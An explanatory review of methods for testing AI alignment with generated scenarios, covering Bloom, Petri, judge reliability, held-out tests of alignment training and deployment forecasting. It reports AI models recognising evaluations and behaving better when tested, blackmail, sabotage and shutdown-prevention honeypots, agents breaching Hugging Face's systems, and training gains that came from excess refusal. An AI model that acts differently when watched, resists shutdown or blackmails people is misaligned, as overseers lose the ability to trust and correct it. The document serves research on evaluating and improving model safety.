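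Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later integrated the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers will regard the results as neutral.

### New scenarios and unknown training data

A newly generated scenario isn't necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether it is depends on the model's training set, and the developers of leading models don't publish theirs. An outside tester therefore usually can't show that a scenario about a conflict of interest in a poetry competition is OOD for a particular model, which may have trained on thousands of similar exercises. The model that writes the scenarios has probably also learned from much of the same public text as the model being tested.

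A developer could search its own training data for similar conversations, but it would need a measure of similarity, which raises the same difficulties as splitting text by distance. Bloom does protect against memorised answers, as long as nobody trains on the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's output could end up in future training data.

### Telling altered models from ordinary ones

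Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom on models with known behaviour. They gave Claude models instructions, hidden from the judge, to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as defending inanimate objects or growing more cheerful during a conversation. They ran 50 scenarios on each altered model and on the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times.

Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. According to Anthropic, the elicitation rate for defending objects rose from nearly 0 to about 70%. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the altered one.

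This is a fairly easy test because Gupta and colleagues used the same description to instruct the altered model and to seed Bloom, so the scenarios tested for exactly what the model had been told to do. A tendency a model picks up by accident in training may be rarer, or appear in a form the description doesn't mention.

They also compared Bloom with an earlier test of self-preferential bias, from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both tests ranked four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. But Bloom had received four example conversations that imitated the earlier test, so the agreement is between two similar tests.

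The ranking was less stable when the settings changed. Gupta and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement at all:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of models, m is the number of settings, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all settings and the average total. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the models that run the test. They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two.

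Those values are less reassuring than they look, because agreement about last place alone can produce a W of 0.6. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 comes fourth under all four settings, for a total of 16, and the other three models swap places so evenly that each totals 8. The average total is 10, so S = 6² + 3 × 2² = 48 and W = 12 × 48 / (16 × 60) = 0.6. The observed 0.66 and 0.63 are hardly higher. The 0.38 is lower, so Sonnet 4.5 can't have come last at every level of reasoning effort. The finding that it is the least biased of the four seems fairly reliable, but the order of the other three doesn't.

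### Judge models as oracles

Bloom's oracle is the judge model. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. These are four of the Spearman correlations:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

With only 40 transcripts, the uncertainty range around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The Claude models had an advantage as judges because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also often gave the same transcript different scores when asked again.

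Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, because a rank correlation can't show whether a judge applies the threshold of 7 correctly. Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human scores in the low and high groups, and the researchers found no systematic error in the few cases of strong disagreement.

A judge can also give similar scores to people for different reasons. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had Claude Opus 4.5 judge conversations from a test of 24 models, and asked five people to score each of 50 conversations. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the average human scores was 0.75, and 84% of the scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. But the people and the judge also marked which faults from a list they had seen in the conversation, and the judge's F1 on these was only 0.11. Petrova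 and Burden suggest that unclear definitions of the faults or the design of the rating page may partly explain the low F1. Until the cause is known, a developer can use such a judge to compare models but shouldn't rely on its account of what went wrong.

### The models that write and act out the scenarios

The model that writes the scenarios can change what a test covers. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions from the same description for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote noticeably more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. A chatbot that shows bias only when a user asks a loaded question could look neutral on GPT-5's version of the test.

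Other settings had similar effects. Adding one loaded example from each side made the questions more loaded in both directions, and letting the language model search the web made them neutral and focused on policy. No version produced many questions about culture, so combining all the versions would still leave culture underrepresented.

The results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four simulator models and used the same judge each time. With three of the simulators, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale for growing more cheerful, but with GPT-5 they differed by only one point. A team that used GPT-5 to simulate the user could have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal.

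Repeated runs with the same seed mostly gave similar rates, but they all used the same models. Small error bars therefore don't include the error from choosing a particular writer or simulator model. To estimate that error, a team would have to repeat the test with different writer and simulator models.

### Fifty tests with the information of fifteen

Bloom has a *diversity* setting that controls what fraction of the scenarios are separate ideas. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests has 10 base scenarios, each with four variations. The poetry competition might reappear with older pupils, a different teacher or a different prize.

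Variations on one scenario tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than unrelated tests. If n tests come in groups of k, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, the effective number of independent tests is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With an assumed correlation of 0.6, the 50 tests are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 14.7, or about 15, independent tests. For an elicitation rate of 40%, this widens the margin of error from about ±14 percentage points to about ±25, which is too wide to distinguish most pairs of models.

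Writing more variations hardly helps. With 100 versions of each of the 10 scenarios, the team would run 1,000 tests but get only as much information as from 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.6) = 16.6 independent tests. That number cannot exceed 10 / 0.6 = 16.7, however many versions Bloom generates. New base scenarios help much more, although those written by one model from one description may also resemble one another.

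The 0.6 is only an illustration, but Gupta and colleagues found the pattern that produces such correlations. Some scenarios brought out the behaviour in nearly every variation and others in almost none. Scenarios with middling averages were unstable, in that small differences in the conversation could change the result. Variations help find these unstable scenarios, even though they add little to the precision of the overall rate.

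### Plausibility and expert knowledge

Petrova and Burden's test provides some evidence on whether people find such scenarios believable. Its 904 scenarios come from an adapted version of Bloom, from Petri, and from people writing by hand. People reviewed all the machine-made ones and removed those that seemed unrealistic or didn't fit the behaviour. Five people with AI experience then rated each of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5. The average was 3.86 for plausibility (how likely the situation is in real use) and 3.91 for how natural the exchange seemed.

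These are decent ratings, and some scenarios scored low because they were deliberate attacks that few ordinary users would attempt. But the figure combines scenarios from all three sources after human review, so it isn't a rating of Bloom's raw output. The raters also didn't score any real conversations for comparison, and those might have averaged below 5 too.

Checking whether a scenario seems plausible to a general reader is a weak test in specialised fields. A scenario about hospital medication could seem natural to most people but absurd to a pharmacist. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their test may miss failures they lack the expertise to recognise.

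*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) explains why this expertise is hard to automate. It tests whether models take a forbidden shortcut under pressure in four high-risk fields, including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each scenario needs a realistic task, a safe way and a harmful way to complete it, and simulated tools that fit together. Writing one requires knowing how people in the field work and which shortcut would tempt them. The researchers considered ordinary crowdsourcing impractical for this.

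The researchers specified the workplaces, job roles, relevant dangers and levels of pressure themselves. Language models then filled in the details, and a program checked that each scenario made the information needed for the safe option obtainable. Next, 54 reviewers from 13 countries, with degrees in subjects such as chemistry, biology and computer science, answered ten questions about the realism and coherence of the scenarios. The researchers removed the scenarios that reviewers flagged as incoherent, which left 979. The pipeline can run in a new field, but new experts would have to supply most of what makes a scenario realistic.

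PropensityBench detects the shortcut with a program that records which tool the tested model uses, so it doesn't need a judge model. The wording of the scenarios still has a large effect on the results. OpenAI's o4-mini took the shortcut in 15.8% of scenarios when the harmful tool had an alarming name and in 59.3% when it had a harmless one, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same. A scenario writer who doesn't know what such tools are called in practice and gives them obviously dangerous names could make a model look much safer than it is.

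### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Among the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in an evaluation. Counting such remarks misses any model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue that a scenario is a test. Some come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves oddly or tool results that contradict each other. Others come from the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority or secret information. Developers can remove the first kind, but the unusual task is often what they want to test.

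To reduce the first kind, Anthropic had a second model check the auditor's messages and send back unrealistic ones, and people rewrote the scenario instructions with more concrete detail. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in Claude models' open remarks about being tested. But the rewritten scenarios also placed the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with routine material, so some models overlooked it. A drop in misbehaviour after such a change may therefore only mean that the models did not notice the opportunity.

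*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on the tested model's remarks. A judge model saw a Petri transcript next to a real one and had to identify the test. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the judge mistook the Petri transcript for the real one in only 4.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system instructions, tool definitions and program code.

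The added realism made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Recognising the test may hardly affect this behaviour, or the improved tests may still have been too recognisable for the model to act as it would in real use. The method is also less portable, since a team that moves to banking or customer service would have to collect real materials from that domain.

Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the tested model could prevent its own shutdown. The judge was almost never fooled at first. Rewriting the instructions raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests if they contained harmful or strange requests. This is a particular problem for OOD testing, because a situation unlike anything in the training data is likely to seem strange, however good the simulation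 is.

### Elicitation rates and real use

Bloom deliberately writes scenarios that invite a behaviour, so its elicitation rate isn't the rate in everyday use. If s stands for a kind of situation and B for the behaviour, then

P(B) = Σ P(s) × P(B | s)

Bloom's scenarios help to estimate P(B | s), how often the behaviour occurs in a given situation, but not P(s), how often users create that situation. Suppose a model flatters users in 40% of one kind of scenario, which arises in one of every 10,000 conversations, and invents a refund policy in 5% of another kind, which arises in one of every 100. Per 100,000 conversations, there will be 4 cases of flattery and 50 of invented policies, so the behaviour with the lower elicitation rate is more common in use.

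OpenAI has tried to predict rates of misbehaviour in everyday use from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, then repeated the count on the new model's actual conversations after its release.

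OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts made by replaying ordinary conversations with an existing test made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. The difficult prompts did so 7 times, about what chance would give. The median error of the rates forecast by replay was a factor of 1.5.

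This is the most direct evidence so far on how tests of this kind relate to real use, but it doesn't measure Bloom's predictive validity, because the difficult prompts came from real users rather than a language model. Like Bloom's scenarios, though, they were chosen to provoke misbehaviour, which could be why they predicted changes so poorly.

The replay method also has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, although it did better where rates changed a lot. One behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. The same grading model counted the misbehaviour before and after release, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both counts and go unnoticed.

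Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. None of them came from Bloom, so Bloom's scenarios might be less conspicuous.

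But a replay can cover only what users already do. It would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, or one that depends on a feature the old model lacked. Generated scenarios can cover both. People outside the laboratories also rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The replays still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, so an outside tester could learn something from them.

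### Reproducing a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether testing could have revealed the behaviours involved. They identified four behaviours from OpenAI's public account of the incident. They first reproduced each by hand in a simplified copy of the original setting, which took a lot of work.

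They then tried to automate it with an auditor built on Petri. The auditor received a general description of one behaviour at a time and little or no information about the original setting. It wrote its own scenarios and simulated the surroundings, and a judge model decided whether the behaviour had occurred. With enough attempts, all four behaviours appeared in a publicly available model.

The number of attempts varied greatly, and the rarest behaviour accounted for most of the total cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for an 80% chance of at least one success is

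N = ln(0.2) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. At a success rate of 50%, three attempts are enough. At 1%, it takes 161. Slocum and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2 by having another model review each round of attempts and suggest new ideas for the next.

However, the auditor looked for these four behaviours because the incident had already happened. Standard tests didn't cover most of them, and Slocum and colleagues say they succeeded by hand only because they knew what they were looking for. They don't explain how anyone could have chosen the right descriptions beforehand. They also reproduced the behaviours separately, whereas the incident resulted from a combination of them over thousands of runs. A single success after many attempts shows that a model can behave this way, but not how likely an accident is.

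To test whether these scenarios predict incidents, researchers would have to write down their descriptions before a model's release, run the same number of attempts on each, and later compare the results with actual incidents. They would also have to count the descriptions that matched no incident, since a long enough list will include almost anything that goes wrong.

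## Generated scenarios as held-out tests of alignment training

A developer who finds that a model blackmails people in a test scenario can train it on similar scenarios in which it behaves well. Repeating the original test afterwards shows little, because the model may have learned to behave well only in scenarios like those. To find out whether the training fixed the fault, the developer needs a *held-out test*, one that played no part in training. It has to differ enough from the training cases that the model can't pass by recognising them, but it must still probe the same fault. For example, bad medical advice wouldn't show that training against blackmail had failed.

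### Same mechanism, different distribution

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned this into an explicit rule. They wanted to know whether AI agents could carry out *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. For each of ten faults, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried out training methods on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five existing benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

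share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark.

One more benchmark per fault stayed hidden from the agents. It had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones, since a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies on instruction are both deceptive but may need different cures. It also had to come from a different distribution, which could mean new scenarios, a new domain or a new task format:

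| What changes | Fault | Visible benchmarks include | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Seeking power | Some text-adventure games from a collection called MACHIAVELLI | Other games from the same collection |
| Domain | Making claims that a source doesn't support | RAGTruth, which checks answers against documents | SummEdits, which checks summaries for consistency |
| Format | Obeying instructions planted in data | Tensor Trust, with attacks from an online game | InjecAgent, where the model works as an agent with tools |

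New games from the same collection are a mild change because they have the same authors, structure and scoring as the old ones. Giving the model tools is a much larger change. For some faults, Chen and colleagues couldn't find a separate benchmark, so they divided a single one in this way. People made all of these choices and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before admitting each benchmark.

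A hidden test is necessary because training can improve a benchmark score without fixing the underlying fault. When a team of agents could see only one benchmark for planted instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Chen and colleagues repeated this with *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Three teams each improved the one benchmark they could see, but the average change on the other refusal benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero.

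Some of the gains also came from refusing more. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. A held-out test made only of harmful requests would also give higher scores to methods that refuse more, so it needs to include harmless requests.

### Benchmarks and invented audits

Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, in which an auditor model generates the scenarios. This takes much less human work than finding a suitable benchmark. For each fault, the auditor receives a short instruction to create a new scenario for a named mechanism, and the judge receives a scoring guide that lists what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

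The training helped on both the hidden benchmarks and the audits. The method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. For each fault, Chen and colleagues then audited whichever of the leading methods had the best hidden score. It was safer than the untrained model for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Because they had chosen this method by its hidden score, only the audit was an entirely fresh test of it.

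There is less agreement about which trained model is safest. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking on the visible benchmarks, 100 times each:

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception: audit score | Planted instructions: audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
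| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods with better benchmark scores also had safer audit results up to the middle of the ranking, but above that, further benchmark gains brought little or no improvement in the audit. The lowest-ranked deception method slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model worse in the audit. Four methods per fault are too few to show whether the audit gains stop at the middle. The agents had optimised for the visible benchmarks, so the hidden ones might track the audits better.

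The test results conflicted more clearly when Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual training methods. For *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the best unusual method beat the usual one on the visible benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the two methods had similar benchmark scores, but the unusual one was far safer in the audit. A developer could therefore choose a different method depending on which test they used. It isn't clear which choice would be right, since Anthropic's own *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

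An audit stops being held out once developers train against it. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by maximising its Petri score. The model reached 65%, close to the 72% of the released version. This result is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models, because the agent had used the same audit to choose the training data.

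### Training close to a test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares training on scenarios similar to the test with training on quite different ones. The test consists of three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In these scenarios the model acts as an agent with tools, whereas nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues think this difference in format largely explains why this misbehavior persisted after that training.

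They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. For a second version, they added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training.

The third dataset, *difficult advice*, differs much more from the test. Here a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude what to do, so the model gives advice and doesn't have to act. The figures show how often the trained models misbehaved in the honeypots:

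| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 | About 1% |

The model trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots and the model trained on advice looked equally good on the honeypots. They differed on Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar scenarios didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

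Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on near-copies of a test, because this removes little of the misbehaviour and makes the rest harder to detect. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only supporting evidence.

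The experiment doesn't prove that the advice data worked better because it was further from the test. Claude had reviewed and rewritten every advice response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The responses to the honeypot-like scenarios were produced with added instructions and a filter but weren't reviewed in this way, so the datasets differ in the quality of their responses as well as in their scenarios. A fairer comparison would rewrite the responses in both datasets.

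Training can also carry over to a test that differs from the training data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so the blackmail scenario is a held-out test for this kind of training.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This result is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios. New scenarios can reveal faults that the old ones miss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

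### How SIGMA writes its scenarios

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, automated the writing of training scenarios almost completely. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model, writes the scenarios, checks them and grades the answers, and it is also the model being trained. People supply a document of principles and a list of 12 domains, such as health, education and engineering. They also supply three *threat models*, or sources of trouble: a malicious user, malicious material such as a web page with planted instructions, and a misaligned model. The method has five steps:

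1. *Contrasts.* For each threat model, Qwen lists pairs of right and wrong behaviour in at most a dozen words, without any setting. An invented example is "reports its own mistake vs hides it". Qwen sees its earlier contrasts, and its instructions ask for a shorter list if the only alternative is to repeat itself.
2. *Seeds.* The program assigns each contrast to one domain, and Qwen turns it into a situation of one or two sentences.
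3. *Filtering.* In a separate call, Qwen acts as a critic. It drops seeds that are too specific, don't fit their domain, or lack a believable harmless or harmful version. It keeps seeds of doubtful quality but drops doubtful duplicates. In the end, 935 seeds remain.
4. *Tasks.* Qwen develops each seed into pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact, and writes grading criteria for them. In one pair, a project leader either lets an assistant keep old research data for later or approves only a single analysis.
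5. *Verification.* Qwen checks that a good sample answer meets the criteria, that bad ones fail, and that everything fits the principles. It also tries both tasks itself, and at least one answer must fail a criterion, which removes trivial pairs. It revises a rejected pair until it passes or the budget runs out.

Zhang and colleagues plan the contrasts between scenarios first, so that the decisions vary as well as the settings. A model that starts from settings such as a hospital, a school and a bank may write the same story about a hidden mistake three times.

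Eight attempts per seed produced 7,137 of a possible 7,480 pairs, so few attempts ultimately failed. Still, leaving out verification and revision in one version of the training raised misbehaviour on a later test from 9.0% to 20.3%. More attempts per seed helped less. In another version, one pair per seed reduced misbehaviour on the same test from 79.1% to 9.8%, two reduced it to 1.1%, and eight reduced it to 3.8%. Bloom's variations on a single scenario similarly add little information.

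The training and test scenarios did not come from the same generator. Qwen wrote the training tasks, but Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four existing benchmarks by other researchers. The format changed too. Each training task is a single message that asks what the model would do and why, whereas in AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment the model acts as an agent. These are the results after Qwen had trained on its own best answers:

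| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | How far the model carries out harmful requests (0 to 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Unethical acts when facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| InstrumentalEval | Pursuit of goals such as avoiding shutdown | 56.6% | 19.7% |
| SycophancyEval | Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% |

The independent authors and the new format make this a reasonably strong test, but two of the results need careful interpretation. The untrained model's score on InstrumentalEval also fell from 56.6% to 17.1% when the researchers switched off its reasoning, because it then refused more often, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

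Agentic Misalignment comes from the same 2025 research as the blackmail honeypot. Qwen 3.6 came out in 2026, so its training data may have included discussions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the scenario became public.

### When one generator writes both sets

A developer who uses a program like SIGMA could easily skip the outside benchmarks, train on nine domains, test on the other three and call the result an OOD test. The test topics would be new, but the same model would have written both sets, so they could still have a lot in common.

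Generated scenarios would probably share a style. Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove several patterns from Claude's scenarios, such as instructions that begin with "You are", users who introduce themselves by name, and messages that are longer and tidier than people usually write. In one prompt they also banned several overused names, including Chen. An example task in Zhang and colleagues' paper, written by Qwen, features a Dr. Chen, and the blackmail test includes a David Chen. Chen is a common surname, so this is weak evidence, but generators from different companies may well share some patterns.

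Generated scenarios can also repeat the same structure. If every scenario contains one temptation and one decisive fact, a model can learn to look for them. Real situations are often less clear, and users seldom end a message by asking the model what it would do.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of situations before training, and training teaches it to behave whenever a message is long and tidy. On every topic, 95% of the generator's scenarios are long and tidy, but only 10% of real messages are. The trained model will misbehave in 0.05 × 40% = 2% of generated scenarios, whether their topics are old or new, and in 0.9 × 40% = 36% of real situations.

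*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) measures how well training carries over by the *generalisation gap*, the score on in-distribution tests minus the score on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. If the developer counted the new topics as OOD, the gap would be zero.

A shared generator also leaves the same gaps in both sets. If it never writes about a kind of situation, the model is neither trained nor tested on it. If it misapplies a principle, it will write wrong grading criteria for both sets, and the model will score well for repeating the mistake. Even separate generators can share gaps, because people reuse each other's lists of domains. Zhang and colleagues adapted their 12 domains from earlier work at OpenAI, so scenarios from one project might not reveal what the other leaves out.

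A test from the same generator can still be useful when a model fails it, because the failure shows that the training didn't carry over even to closely related cases, but a pass is much harder to interpret.

### Checks with independent tests

Developers can look for these problems with scenarios from another generator, a different format, or tests based on human writing or real events. Chen and colleagues' study includes a partial check. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the training methods, including the templates for much of the data, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the audit scenarios, so the two models could share tendencies. The hidden benchmarks, most of which came from other research groups, also showed improvement for all ten faults, so shared tendencies are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

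In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scenarios designed to encourage traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. Such broad gains would be surprising if the model had learned only the quirks of its training scenarios.

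Some researchers already treat new scenarios from the same generator as in-distribution. *ATBench* (2026) does so for a small model trained to judge whether an agent's actions are safe, using 2,000 generated records of agents at work. Its OOD test is R-Judge, a benchmark built from records of real agent interactions, and the model improved there too.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first tried to teach models that harmful behaviour belongs only in conversations with a special marker, then trained them on harmful advice. They ran two tests without the marker. The in-distribution test had 280 new questions from the pipeline that produced the training questions, and the OOD test combined six separately built evaluations.

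| Test | Misaligned answers without the preparation | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same pipeline | 49% | 21% |
| Six separate evaluations | 41% | 17% |

The rate fell by 57% on the first test and 59% on the second, so sharing a generator did not inflate the measured benefit here. But the study also supports the worry about superficial cues, because prompts that resembled those used in the harmful training brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the marker. The method also worked less reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

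A test can use a judge that is independent of training even if its scenarios are not. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used Qwen 3 32B for the final grading of models trained on scores from GPT-5 mini, and vice versa. This prevents a model from doing well merely by learning what its training judge rewards, but it doesn't check for patterns shared by the training and test scenarios.

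Researchers would have to keep the topics and the fault constant to measure the effect of a shared generator directly. They could train a model on one generator's scenarios, then test it on new scenarios from that generator, from an unrelated generator and from people. None of these studies made that comparison. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the separate evaluations also covered different behaviour, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect of the generator.
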